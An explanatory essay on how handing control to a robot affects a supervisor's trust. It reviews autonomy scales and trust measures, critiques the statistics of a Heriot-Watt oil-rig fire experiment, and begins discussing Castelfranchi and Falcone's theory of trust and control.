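# How handing control to a robot in an emergency affects the supervisor's trust

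## Supervisors, levels of autonomy and trust

In research on robots and automation, a supervisor is the person responsible for a machine's work, who can direct it, approve what it proposes, or stop it. *Challenges in Collaborative HRI for Remote Robot Teams* (Hastie, Robb and colleagues, 2019) describes a human-robot interaction (HRI) experiment at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, in which the scenario is a fire on an offshore oil platform. The platform has a wheeled robot that can put the fire out, a walking robot that can inspect, and several small quadcopters. The one human in charge is elsewhere and talks to the robots through an assistant, which is itself a robot with a face and a voice. The team has three minutes to locate the fire and deal with it, or everyone on the platform has to evacuate.

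The supervisor could choose each robot and its destination, approve or reject moves the assistant proposes, or watch while the machines handle the whole response. These arrangements differ in how much attention they demand and how likely the supervisor is to catch a mistake. They may also differ in how much the supervisor trusts the robot afterwards, but that is harder to establish because nobody can observe trust directly and people use the word to mean several things.

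### Ten levels of autonomy

The level of autonomy, which many sources call the "level of automation", is how much of the deciding and acting a machine does without its supervisor. The best-known scale has ten steps and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the two engineers wanted to counter the notion, popular at the time, that a system was either automated or not. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) revised the scale's wording. The table below applies the revised version to the decision of which robot to send to a fire in the platform's east tower.

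| Level | What the machine does | The fire in the east tower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The supervisor works out which robots are free, picks the wheeled one and orders it to the tower. |
| 4 | Suggests one action | The assistant recommends the wheeled robot. The supervisor still has to give the order, and can give a different one. |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The assistant asks whether to send the wheeled robot. The robot leaves on a "yes" and otherwise stays where it is. |
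| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The assistant announces that the wheeled robot will leave in ten seconds. If the supervisor does nothing, it leaves. |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The wheeled robot is already on its way when the supervisor hears of it. |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The robots fight the fire. The supervisor gets no report and has no say. |

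The levels missing from the table are similar to those next to them. At level 2 the machine lists every option, and at level 3 it lists only a few. Levels 8 and 9 are like level 7, except that the machine tells the supervisor about the action only if the supervisor asks (level 8) or only if the machine decides to (level 9).

In an emergency, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because at level 6 the robot acts if the supervisor doesn't respond, instead of waiting. If a second alarm distracts the supervisor for half a minute, a level 5 robot stays idle while the fire grows. A level 6 robot goes, though nobody has checked whether it is the right robot or the right tower. At level 7 the supervisor can still call the robot back, but this uses up some of the three minutes.

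A level number alone can mislead, because authors number the levels differently. A machine that suggests one option is at level 4 in the later version of the scale but at level 3 in the 1978 wording, as reproduced in a presentation at GSAW (2020), a workshop on satellite ground systems. Labels also vary. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) had people supervise four simulated drones at levels 1, 4, 5 and 7, and called these conditions manual, advice, consent and veto. Readers could mistake their "veto" for level 6, but it is level 7, at which the drone classifies a target and the human may correct it afterwards.

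Some critics complained that the scale gives designers no guidance on which level to choose. Sheridan replies in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the original report was never meant to give any. A single number can also describe one decision but seldom a whole machine. Parasuraman and his co-authors therefore separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can have its own level. On the platform, the quadcopters might search for the fire without being asked (high), the supervisor might choose the response (low), and the wheeled robot might find its own way to the tower (high).

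### Handover, takeover and what changes hands

Handover transfers control from the human to the machine, and takeover returns it. Either can apply to a single decision or to the rest of the mission. Systems also differ in who can start the exchange. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) uses a simulated search and rescue task to compare human-initiative control, where only the operator can switch the level of autonomy, with mixed-initiative control, where the robot's software can switch it too. This difference matters for any claim about how handover affects trust. An operator who raises the level may do so because their trust is already high, whereas the software can raise it without the operator choosing to.

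Control can pass from the supervisor to the robot, or back, during a mission. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a robot that must either keep surveying a building or help a civilian get out. They think the robot should pass such a decision to a human, and that teams should write down before deployment which conditions will change the level of autonomy.

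It also matters which kind of control is handed over. Somebody who steers a robot with a joystick controls its movement, while somebody who tells it to inspect the north tower controls its goal and leaves the route, the speed and the obstacles to the machine. Hastie and her co-authors define control as authority over the goal. Even their participants with high control only name a robot and a place, and never drive anything. That arrangement would count as a good deal of autonomy in the underwater work of the 1970s, where the operator often moved the manipulator arm directly by hand. So we may learn little from a result about handing over goals about what happens when supervisors hand over the joystick, since they feel every hesitation of the machine and can compare its performance with their own practised skill.

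### Trust, reliance and reliability

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on organisations. In 1995, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party". This last condition is hard to apply to supervisors, whose job is to monitor and control. A supervisor may feel at ease with a robot because a stop button is within reach. Some theorists therefore distinguish strict trust, in the machine itself, from broad trust, in the machine together with the checks on it.

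The standard definition of trust in machines comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability". Like the definition by Mayer and his colleagues, it requires that something be at stake, which an experiment in a campus laboratory can only imitate. Mayer and his colleagues define trust as a willingness to act, whereas Lee and See place it one step earlier in a sequence they borrow from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. Reliance, the act of using or following the machine, is therefore a behaviour, while trust is an attitude.

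Circumstances can lead people to rely on machines they do not trust. Rebensky and her co-authors cite earlier work in which a heavy workload led operators to use automation even when their trust in it was low. On the platform, a supervisor with three alarms sounding may approve every proposal because there is no time to think of a better one. Conversely, Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and mean to use it but are too busy to switch it on. When company policy or regulation requires people to use automation they distrust, some "creatively disable" it, according to *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Lewis, Sycara and Walker, 2018).

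Reliability, how often the machine performs correctly, depends on the machine and the task, and people's trust can stop matching it. Lewis and his colleagues describe an experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray in which an automatic controller kept producing faults. Operators' trust reached its lowest point only after six trials, then slowly recovered although the faults continued. Lewis and his colleagues also report studies in which faults that people expected did not necessarily reduce their trust, perhaps because people can plan around predictable failures.

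How much operators rely on automation can also differ from how reliable it is. Lee and See give the example of paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the equipment could have brought.

Much of the research has ignored these distinctions. Lewis and his colleagues observe that most studies of trust in automation have related a machine's reliability to how much people used it, often without measuring trust at all. Studies that don't measure trust use the word for whatever links reliability to use, which could equally be workload or habit.

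### Calibration, and why more trust is not always better

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's reliability. If the wheeled robot succeeds on 70 of every 100 calls, Lee and See would call it overtrust if the supervisor expects 90 successes and distrust if the supervisor expects 50. Raising trust by twenty points would correct the distrustful supervisor's expectation but would make a well-calibrated supervisor overtrust the robot. Researchers who find higher trust after a handover therefore can't tell whether the change is good or bad unless they also establish how well the robot performs.

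Both kinds of error have had consequences outside the laboratory. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Lee and See cite the accident as a case of misplaced trust, along with that of pilots who left the autopilot engaged while it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. The paper mills are their example of too little trust. All three cases show behaviour, from which trust has to be inferred. The ship's crew left the system alone for a day, so it is reasonable to infer that they trusted it, but nobody asked them to rate their trust at the time.

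Averaging across robots can hide poor calibration. Suppose the wheeled robot succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the walking robot 60, while the supervisor estimates 80 and 75. Trust and reliability both average 77.5, so the supervisor looks perfectly calibrated overall but will check the wheeled robot too often and the walking robot too seldom. Lee and See call this a failure of resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. They also call for specificity, meaning trust in particular functions, since a robot that navigates well may still be poor at judging whether a fire is out.

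Webb and Hunt's approach is to aim for enough trust for the task in hand, which they call satisficing, rather than as much trust as possible. They therefore consider lowering trust a legitimate aim. If conditions change and the robot becomes a poor match for the job, they say someone should reduce the team's trust in it. They add that a team can instead take back some control, so that the situation requires less trust. For example, a supervisor who doubts the robot's judgement might drop from level 7 to level 5 and carry on.

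Trust is difficult to calibrate in an emergency because supervisors have little evidence about the robot. Rescue teams often form on the spot, around robots that nobody present has used before. Their trust, which Webb and Hunt call swift trust, then rests on information people bring with them, such as their opinion of the fire service or the military branch that supplied the robot. That information may have very little to do with the robot itself, and three minutes leave few chances to correct it.

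### How researchers measure trust

Most studies measure trust by asking people questions. Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale, which Hastie and her colleagues used in the oil-rig experiment, has 40 items in its full form and 14 in its short one. For each item, respondents estimate what percentage of the time, from 0 to 100, the robot will behave in a certain way, such as acting consistently, following directions, providing feedback or having errors. The researcher reverses the scores for unfavourable items, then averages all the items to get the trust score. A change of ten points on a single item therefore moves a 14-item score by less than one point.

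The percentages make the scale appealingly concrete, but they also bring it close to a forecast of reliability. Someone who answers that the robot will have errors 10 per cent of the time has made an estimate about the machine, without saying whether they would rely on it when something was at stake. HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), a review page hosted at George Mason University, notes that Schaefer's 2016 paper doesn't define trust and identifies only 11 of the 14 short-form items. The paper meets 31 per cent of the database's criteria for developing and reporting a scale. That score reflects documentation, and a thinly documented scale may still work.

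On two of the short-form items, supervisors rate how often the robot will follow directions and perform exactly as instructed. A supervisor who has been giving orders all along can answer from experience, but one who handed everything over gave few or no instructions and has to guess. These items therefore measure somewhat different things at different levels of autonomy, which could explain part of any gap between the scores.

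The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) is broader. Ullman and Malle (2019), in *MDMT*, divide trust into four dimensions, reliable, capable, ethical and sincere, with four items for each. The first two make up capacity trust and the other two make up moral trust, which covers words such as "candid", "principled" and "has integrity". The scale comes with a definition of trust that includes accepting vulnerability. HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) rates the scale at 62 per cent and notes that a newer version is available. Ullman and Malle reported how consistently the items agree with one another but no test of validity, while Schaefer reported a test of validity but no figure for consistency. The moral items may not suit a firefighting robot, because it is unclear what sincerity would mean for a wheeled vehicle. They make more sense for an assistant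 that talks, since it can misrepresent what the other robots are doing.

A single question ("how much do you trust the robot right now?") gives none of this detail, but it is quick enough to repeat during a mission without much interruption. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared a single rating with the MDMT and another validated questionnaire in a simulated COVID-19 triage, and found the three equally sensitive to changes in trust. Trust changed in that study because a robot made errors, which is a strong and obvious stimulus. A change in who decides, with the robot performing equally well throughout, is subtler, and the study does not show whether any of the three measures would detect its effect on trust.

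That doubt persisted in 2025. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) is motivated by the concern that existing surveys, which researchers developed for trust between people or for conventional automation, may miss what is distinctive about working with autonomous agents. Anyone using the study's figures should consult the corrigendum (2025) in the same volume of proceedings. In a small experiment, a null result on a questionnaire is weak evidence that trust did not change, because the items may have missed the change.

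Self-reports also have more ordinary weaknesses. Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams*, list social desirability among them, the tendency to give the answer that seems expected. Webb and Hunt add that people understand the same words differently and have different ideas of what a robot is.

Researchers can instead infer trust from behaviour. Rebensky and her colleagues counted how often participants took a picture manually when a drone could have taken it, and treated the count as a sign of distrust. Hartzler compared behaviour with a running self-rating of trust in a search and rescue task. The rates at which participants verified and rejected the machine's output varied with the trust they reported at the time, and behaviours that indicate high trust were more common when the ratings were high. This gives some support to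 both methods, although behaviour and ratings may still have differed at many individual moments. Webb and Hunt describe a less direct indicator, the degree to which a person and a robot synchronise their movements, but both must be in the same place, so it cannot be used with a supervisor onshore.

Observed reliance is useful as a measure of trust because the supervisor's choice has consequences, but an overloaded supervisor looks the same as a trusting one. Reliance is also hard to compare across levels of autonomy, because the level determines what the supervisor can do. At level 5, supervisors rely on the machine by approving its action. At level 6, they do so by not objecting, but a supervisor who has not noticed the announcement will not object either. At level 10, the supervisor has no alternative to the machine, so the number of interventions would be zero regardless of trust.

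## The oil-rig experiment: what it did and what its numbers support

Hastie and colleagues asked each participant to rate their trust twice, once after a mission in which the participant made the choices and once after one in which they approved the assistant's choices. They report in their abstract that trust is likely to be higher overall if the supervisor's first experience involves "handing over control of the emergency situation to the robotic assistant". The evidence is a difference on one of fourteen questionnaire items between two groups of about a dozen students. The significance test for that difference probably counted every student twice.

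### A fire nobody could see

*Towards a Conversational Agent for Remote Robot-Human Teaming*, a companion paper by Lopes, Robb and colleagues on the same sessions, reports that the participants were 25 students from various disciplines. They took part for the chance to win a shopping voucher. The researchers gave them a printed plan of the rig and list of the robots, and told them to avoid evacuation at all costs. The participants had to deal with the fire and assess the damage.

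The assistant was a Furhat, a robot head with a human-like face projected from behind. It blinked but otherwise did little with its face or neck. *CRWIZ* (Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and colleagues, 2020), a later paper from the same laboratory, mentions that participants in the original study had nothing else to look at. They knew about the wheeled robot's progress only from what the assistant told them.

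The experiment used a method known as Wizard of Oz, in which a hidden person, here a researcher, operates a machine that participants believe acts by itself. The Wizard watched through a webcam and picked the assistant's next sentence from a short list, which the software changed at each stage of the mission. The software also filled in details such as a robot's name. The Wizard typed only about 2 per cent of the utterances from scratch, so the sessions were probably fairly similar. But participants were partly judging the competence of the researcher, who had trained for the role and read the manuals.

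Chiyah Garcia and colleagues report that 96 per cent of the laboratory conversations ended with the fire out, which would be 48 of 50 if all 25 people completed both missions. The laboratory version was evidently easier than a similar scenario the group ran online, with a six-minute limit and robots that moved at realistic speeds, in which only 14 of 145 pairs of crowdworkers resolved the emergency. Lopes and colleagues give the average time on task in the laboratory as 228 seconds, well over the three-minute limit, so either the limit did not cover the whole task or the Wizard did not enforce it strictly.

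The robots had a high success rate and did about equally well for everybody, so differences in their performance are unlikely to explain differences in trust. The high success rate also limits the results to robots that work.

### Choosing against approving

In the high-control mission, the assistant asked which robot it should send to put out the fire. The participant named one and could add orders, such as sending a quadcopter to another tower. In the low-control mission, the assistant said it would check which robots were free. It then reported that a wheeled robot was available and asked whether to send it, and the participant said yes.

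Low control was therefore level 5 on the ten-level scale. High control was near the bottom of the scale, since the assistant offered no recommendation. No participant experienced level 6 or above. The supervisor still had to agree to the assistant's proposals, so "handing over control of the emergency" overstates what happened, and the result doesn't show how trust changes when a robot acts without waiting for an answer.

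The two missions may also have differed less in practice than in design. On average the assistant spoke 44 times per mission and the participant 10 times, in turns of about three words. Requests to the participant made up just under 7 per cent of what the assistant said, or about three per mission, so the contrast between choosing and approving involved only a few exchanges. These averages combine both conditions, and neither paper gives them separately. Lopes and colleagues say only that the high-control dialogue "encouraged" people to take more control. The number of turns varied a great deal between participants (the standard deviation was 7.7), so some people with high control may have used very little of it.

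The conditions probably differed in more than the amount of control. Participants complained about the slow pace, and Lopes and colleagues trace some of the delays to moments when a participant asked the Wizard's opinion and no ready-made sentence fitted. People who have to choose a robot themselves have more reason to ask for an opinion. If high control led to more delays, and participants took them for faults, they would expect more errors from the assistant for a reason that has little to do with who was in charge. The published figures don't show whether this happened.

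### The reported result

After each mission, participants filled in the 14-item version of Schaefer's trust scale. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to start with low control and the rest with high control. This is a crossover design, in which everyone experiences both conditions and the order varies.

Hastie and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the conditions. They then grouped participants by the order in which they had met the conditions, reasoning that the first version of the system might affect people's later behaviour and answers. Answers then differed significantly on one item, the percentage of the time the robot will have errors. The median answer was 10 among those who had begun with low control and 20 among those who had begun with high control (W = 429.5, p < 0.05).

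The paper gives no means, no measure of spread and no separate figures for the two missions. It also doesn't report the other thirteen items or the total trust score by order. A ten-point difference on one item barely changes the total, which varied widely. Lopes and colleagues report an average of 79.2 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 13.4. The claim that trust was higher "overall" therefore needs support from other items, and the paper gives none.

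The experiment also doesn't show which group judged the robot more accurately. If a failed mission counts as an error, the error rate was about 4 per cent, so an expectation of 10 was closer than one of 20. If people counted every long pause and misunderstood request, 20 might be too low. Lower expected errors mean higher trust on this scale, but not necessarily better-calibrated trust.

### Fifty ratings from twenty-five people

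The value of W shows how the researchers probably did the test. The following calculations use the published figures but are not the researchers' own.

W comes from a rank test for two separate groups. One common version pairs every rating in one group with every rating in the other and counts how often the first group's rating is higher, with ties counting as half. Groups of 12 and 13 people, with one rating each, form 12 × 13 = 156 pairs, so W cannot exceed 156. Another version ranks all the ratings from lowest to highest and adds up one group's ranks. All 25 ranks add up to only 325, so neither version can produce a W of 429.5, however the ratings are divided between the groups.

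This rules out an otherwise natural reading of the paper, that the test used only the questionnaires from after the second mission. Unless the number is a misprint, the researchers must have included both ratings from each person. That gives groups of 24 and 26 ratings, and 624 pairs with one rating from each group. A W of 429.5 then means that the rating from the person who began with high control was higher in about 69 per cent of pairs. If order made no difference, W would average 312 with a standard deviation of 51.5, so the observed value is 2.28 standard deviations above the average. The corresponding p is 0.022, which fits the reported "p < 0.05".

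This test wrongly assumes that the fifty ratings are unrelated. Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a guideline on reporting crossover trials in medicine, that measurements from the same participant are not independent, and say the analysis should use paired data. A student who is sceptical of machines, for example, will tend to expect many errors after both missions. If every student gave exactly the same answer twice, the second set of answers would add no information, but the test would still treat it as a separate sample.

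The size of the correction depends on r, the correlation between a person's two ratings. For two groups of people, with two ratings per person, the correct z is approximately 2.28 divided by the square root of 1 + r.

| Correlation between a person's two ratings | Corrected z | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the test's assumption) | 2.28 | 0.02 |
| 0.27 | 2.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.35 | 1.96 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 0.06 |
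| 0.8 | 1.70 | 0.09 |
| 1 (identical answers) | 1.61 | 0.11 |

A correlation above about 0.35 takes the result past the usual threshold. Ties, which are common when people answer in round tens, would raise z a little and so raise the 0.35 limit slightly.

The paper doesn't report the correlation, but it can be estimated from a later experiment by the same laboratory. In *Seeing eye to eye* (Robb, Lopes and colleagues, 2023), 31 people managed two rig fires, one with a Furhat robot and one with a smart speaker, and rated their trust on the same 14-item scale. Average trust was 83.55 with the robot and 83.02 with the speaker. The standard deviations (12.0 and 13.6) and the paired test result (t = 0.367) imply a correlation of about 0.8 between a person's two total scores. The correlation for a single item is likely to be lower, because one item is usually noisier than an average of fourteen.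 *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined 30 outcomes from published within-subject experiments in social science and found a median of 0.27 for a closely related measure. With that figure, the oil-rig result would just remain statistically significant. A reasonable guess is that the correct p lies between 0.04 and 0.09, which is weak evidence.

The same mistake would have had the opposite effect on the comparison between high and low control. Each person met both conditions so that their general scepticism would cancel out when one rating was subtracted from the other. A test that treats the ratings as unrelated leaves that scepticism in as noise. If the correlation between each person's two ratings is 0.8, the margin of error is more than twice as wide as it should be. Hastie and colleagues don't say which test they used for this comparison. If it treated the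 ratings as unrelated, they could have missed a real difference. With ratings as consistent as those in the 2023 experiment, a paired test on 25 people would have had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference in the total score.

### One significant item out of fourteen

When there is no real effect, a test at the 5 per cent level gives a false positive one time in twenty. Fourteen such tests on unrelated items have a 51 per cent chance of giving at least one false positive, since the chance of avoiding one every time is 0.95^14, or 0.49. Items on a trust scale are related, because somebody who thinks a robot dependable will probably also think it predictable. This lowers the chance of at least one false positive, but it would fall to 5 per cent only if all fourteen items measured exactly the same thing.

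The researchers may have run more than fourteen tests, because they compared the conditions before they compared the orders. If they tested every item both ways, they ran 28 tests, and the chance of at least one false positive would be as high as 76 per cent.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For fourteen tests the threshold becomes 0.0036, and the oil-rig result misses it by a wide margin even at its original p of 0.022. The correction is harsh when items overlap. A less strict approach is to check whether the other thirteen items leaned the same way. If people who began with low control also found the robot more reliable, more consistent and so on, by margins too small to be significant individually, the errors item would look like the strongest sign of a general pattern. If the other items leaned both ways, the result would look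 like chance.

A single question can measure trust as well as a longer questionnaire, as one did in *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors*. But the researchers in that study chose their question in advance to stand for trust as a whole, while the errors item in the oil-rig experiment stood out only after the analysis. The errors item is also one of the narrower items on the scale, and presumably one of the three short-form items that HRI Scale Database could not identify.

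### What a comparison of orders can estimate

Even if there were none of these statistical problems and the two orders really did produce different ratings, that wouldn't directly show that handing over control raises trust. Writing down what goes into each rating helps explain why.

In the standard model of a crossover experiment, a rating is the sum of five parts: the person's tendency to rate high or low, the period (first or second mission), the condition, any carryover from the previous condition, and noise. Carryover is an effect of the first condition that persists into the second, so only ratings from the second mission can contain it.

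Let *a* be the average number of errors per hundred that people expect after a first mission with high control. Let *t* be the change due to low control, *p* the change due to being on a second mission, *c*<sub>L</sub> the carryover from a low-control first mission, and *c*<sub>H</sub> the carryover from a high-control one. If random assignment made the two groups alike, their average ratings should be as follows.

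| Order | After the first mission | After the second mission |
|---|---|---|
| Low control, then high | *a* + *t* | *a* + *p* + *c*<sub>L</sub> |
| High control, then low | *a* | *a* + *p* + *t* + *c*<sub>H</sub> |

Hastie and colleagues pooled both ratings and compared the rows. The top row averages *a* + (*t* + *p* + *c*<sub>L</sub>)/2 and the bottom row averages *a* + (*t* + *p* + *c*<sub>H</sub>)/2. Subtracting the second from the first leaves (*c*<sub>L</sub> − *c*<sub>H</sub>)/2, half the difference between the two carryovers. The effect of low control, *t*, cancels because each group had one mission of each kind. The pooled comparison therefore tests whether the two kinds of first mission have different carryovers.

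The comparison within each person, low control minus high control, has a different flaw. It gives *t* − *p* − *c*<sub>L</sub> in the top row and *t* + *p* + *c*<sub>H</sub> in the bottom row. Averaging the two cancels the period effect and leaves *t* + (*c*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>L</sub>)/2, which is the effect of control plus half the carryover difference. Liu and Zhang derive the same expression for a more general model in which effects may vary from person to person. They add that carryover doesn't bias the estimate if it is equal on average in the two orders. If it is unequal, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

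Ratings from the first mission don't have this problem. Low minus high is (*a* + *t*) − *a* = *t*. That mission was, on its own, an ordinary randomised experiment with 12 people in one group and 13 in the other, and nothing that happened later can affect the comparison. In the second mission alone, low minus high is *t* + *c*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>L</sub>, which includes the whole carryover difference.

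### Four averages with several explanations

Suppose that people who began with low control expected 10 errors per hundred on average after both missions, while those who began with high control expected 20 after both. These means are invented, but chosen to match the published medians. They reproduce both findings of the experiment, because the low-control and high-control conditions each average 15 and so do not differ, while the two groups differ by 10.

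A lasting first impression could explain these numbers. On this account, low control makes people expect ten fewer errors in the first mission, and people keep the opinion they formed in that mission when the arrangement changes. In the model, *t* is −10, *c*<sub>L</sub> is −10 and *c*<sub>H</sub> is +10, assuming the period makes no difference.

The four averages are equally consistent with control and order having no effect. With only a dozen people in each group, the students who began with high control might have been more sceptical of robots already, and so given higher ratings both times. Random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely, and the p-value is supposed to measure how unlikely. But once the test accounts for the repeated ratings, chance remains a plausible explanation. A questionnaire before the first mission could have shown whether the groups already differed, but the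 paper reports none.

Another explanation is that low control has opposite effects at different times. Approving proposals may reassure a beginner who doesn't know which robot does what, but may seem restrictive or slow to somebody who has already run a mission. Low control would then lower expected errors by ten in the first mission and raise them by ten in the second, which gives the same four averages without any carryover. Dwan and colleagues note that a design with two conditions and two periods cannot separate these possibilities.

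The first-impression account also requires rather strong carryover, enough to cancel the effect of the second condition completely. In the example, the difference between *c*<sub>H</sub> and *c*<sub>L</sub> is 20, twice the size of the effect that produced it, but Liu and Zhang describe carryover as usually weaker than the original effect.

That could happen simply because participants answered the same fourteen items twice within a short time. Somebody who remembers writing 10 may write 10 again, even if their trust has changed.

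The 2023 experiment with the robot head and the speaker gives some support for lasting first impressions. Robb and colleagues found that people who met the robot first gave both assistants higher satisfaction ratings than people who met the speaker first, with medians of 4.5 and 4 on a five-point scale. However, this result concerns satisfaction rather than trust, and the experiment varied the assistant's body without changing who made the decisions. The comparison also seems to have pooled two ratings per person, which would give it the same weakness as the earlier one.

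Adding the expressions above shows that the first-mission difference always equals the within-person difference plus the difference between the orders. If the conditions really came out about equal in the oil-rig data, the first-mission averages must have differed by about as much as the pooled averages did, and in the same direction. This is encouraging for Hastie and colleagues, because it is the comparison they would want, but it involves only 25 ratings. If 69 per cent of the pairs favoured the same group there too, z would be about 1.6 and p about 0.11, which would agree with their claim in direction but be too weak to establish it.

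### Why a test for carryover does not settle the matter

In 1965, Grizzle proposed that medical trials test for carryover before deciding whether to use the second period. If the test is significant, the researcher discards the second period and analyses only the first. If not, the researcher uses both. Applied to the oil rig, this procedure would treat the significant difference between the orders as carryover, and analysing the first mission alone might seem to solve the problem.

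The procedure is flawed because its two tests share data. Peter Freeman showed in *Statistics in Medicine* in 1989 that the preliminary test is highly correlated with the analysis of the first period, so the procedure gives too many false positives even when there is no carryover. If sceptical students happen to be assigned to the group that starts with high control, they raise that group's ratings in both missions. The carryover test detects this difference, so the researcher analyses only the first mission, where the same students produce the same difference.

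If the correlation between a person's two ratings is 0.8, the correlation between the carryover and first-mission test statistics is about 0.95. A rough calculation from those figures shows that if neither control nor order has any effect, but the carryover test is significant by chance, the first-mission test will also be significant about seven times in ten, not the one in twenty that the researcher believes.

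The procedure can also miss carryover that is present. Liu and Zhang applied it to a survey experiment with 453 people and a three-point scale. The carryover test had a good chance of detecting a gap only if it was at least 0.34 points, while the first-period comparison had a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.20. A non-significant carryover test is therefore poor evidence that carryover is absent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true effect 92 per cent of the time with no carryover gap, but as little as 43 per cent of the time with a gap of 0.19 points.

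Freeman concluded that the procedure was too misleading to be of practical use. More than thirty years later, Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, still came across it often enough to write a short article with a simple simulation, urging people not to revive it. In their guideline, Dwan and colleagues advise against testing for carryover at all and ask researchers to explain in advance why they expect carryover to be negligible.

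Hastie and colleagues treated the difference between the orders as the finding itself, rather than following Grizzle's procedure. But their analysis has a similar structure, because they looked at the orders after they had compared the conditions and found no significant difference, and then interpreted the result as an effect of initial control. The same warning applies to anyone who obtains the raw ratings and analyzes only the first mission because the orders differed. The first-mission comparison is unbiased if researchers commit to it beforehand, whatever the other tests show, but not if they choose it because the order difference was significant.

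There is an argument against routinely relying on first-period data. Willan and Pater (1986), in *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial*, calculated how much carryover would make separate groups of patients preferable to a crossover. They concluded that in many situations the amount was substantial and unlikely to occur. But they were considering chronic diseases, where a treatment relieves symptoms temporarily. Medical researchers can also wait for the first treatment to leave the body before starting the second. A break between sessions will not make a supervisor forget which robot puts out fires, so there is much less reason to assume that carryover is small in an experiment on trust.

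### How Hastie and colleagues read it

To explain the result, the researchers suggest that in a low-control mission the human learns from the robot which actions lead to success, and can then take over in the next mission "with confidence". They also connect the result with the traditional view that trust and control oppose each other, while citing Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, in which the two can be complementary.

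The explanation is plausible for students who had never managed a rig fire. Participants' confidence after a demonstration may be confidence in themselves, because seeing the wheeled robot put out a fire teaches them what to ask for next time. Better requests make the mission go more smoothly, so participants may then expect fewer errors from the assistant. If so, the benefit comes from watching a competent example, and a two-minute training video might work as well as handing over control.

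If confidence comes from taking over after a demonstration, expected errors should be lowest in the second mission of the group that began with low control. If handing over control raises trust straight away, the difference should already appear after the first mission. The published medians combine the two missions, so they don't show which explanation fits better.

Hastie and colleagues call the study initial and warn that experts might respond differently. An expert who has run emergency drills for years may prefer a high level of control throughout, and gain little from watching a robot follow a standard procedure they already know. The researchers recommend that an assistant vary how much control it gives people at the start according to their role and expertise. All their participants were students, so the experiment did not test this recommendation, which is based on a review of earlier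 work that lists expertise among the factors in trust.

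## Whether control and trust oppose or support each other

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, argue that control excludes strict trust, which is trust in the other party itself. This fits with how checking on somebody usually looks like a sign of distrust. But they argue that control is compatible with broad trust, which also takes the circumstances and the checks into account. Their theory is consistent with both the result that Hastie and colleagues reported and the opposite result.

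### From belief to delegation

Castelfranchi and Falcone's *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000) treats trust as a set of beliefs about another party, always in relation to a goal. Suppose the supervisor wants the fire in the east tower out and is thinking of sending the wheeled robot. To trust it, the supervisor has to believe that it can put out such a fire (competence), that it will do so once sent (disposition), and that the robot is necessary, or at least better than going without it (dependence). Together these beliefs support the expectation that the fire will go out.

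When the trusted party is a person, disposition includes an intention to do the job and enough persistence to finish it. The theory does not require the trusted party to have a mind, although the paper then discusses only parties that do. A wheeled robot has no intentions, but its software might send it back to the charger when its battery runs low, even if the fire is still burning. A supervisor who knows this has a reason to doubt the robot's disposition, even if it handles a hose well.

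The strength of these beliefs gives the degree of trust. In simplified form, the formula is:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × disposition

Opportunity is the supervisor's confidence that circumstances will let the robot succeed. If the supervisor puts ability at 0.9, disposition at 0.95 and the chance of a clear corridor at 0.8, the degree of trust is their product, about 0.68. Strict trust leaves out the corridor, because its state is not the robot's doing, and is about 0.86. Multiplying the values assumes that the three beliefs are independent, which is doubtful. Castelfranchi and Falcone observe that someone who trusts another's abilities will also expect them to cope better with obstacles.

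They separate the factors because the same overall chance of success can call for different decisions. A capable robot facing a blocked corridor and a clumsy one facing a clear corridor may be equally likely to succeed, but clearing the corridor helps only the capable one. Some supervisors might also send one robot and not the other.

The supervisor then decides whether this much trust is enough for the risk. The theory includes a separate limit on acceptable damage, so a supervisor might refuse to let a robot work beside a gas line even if an accident is very unlikely. If there is enough trust, the supervisor delegates, which means making the robot's action part of their own plan.

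Control consists of feedback, which is finding out whether the robot is doing what it should, and intervention, which is stepping in if it isn't. A supervisor with a camera but no stop button has only feedback. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, list four options for who checks the robot: the supervisor, the robot itself, a third party such as a quadcopter, or nobody.

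### Trust has degrees, but does delegation?

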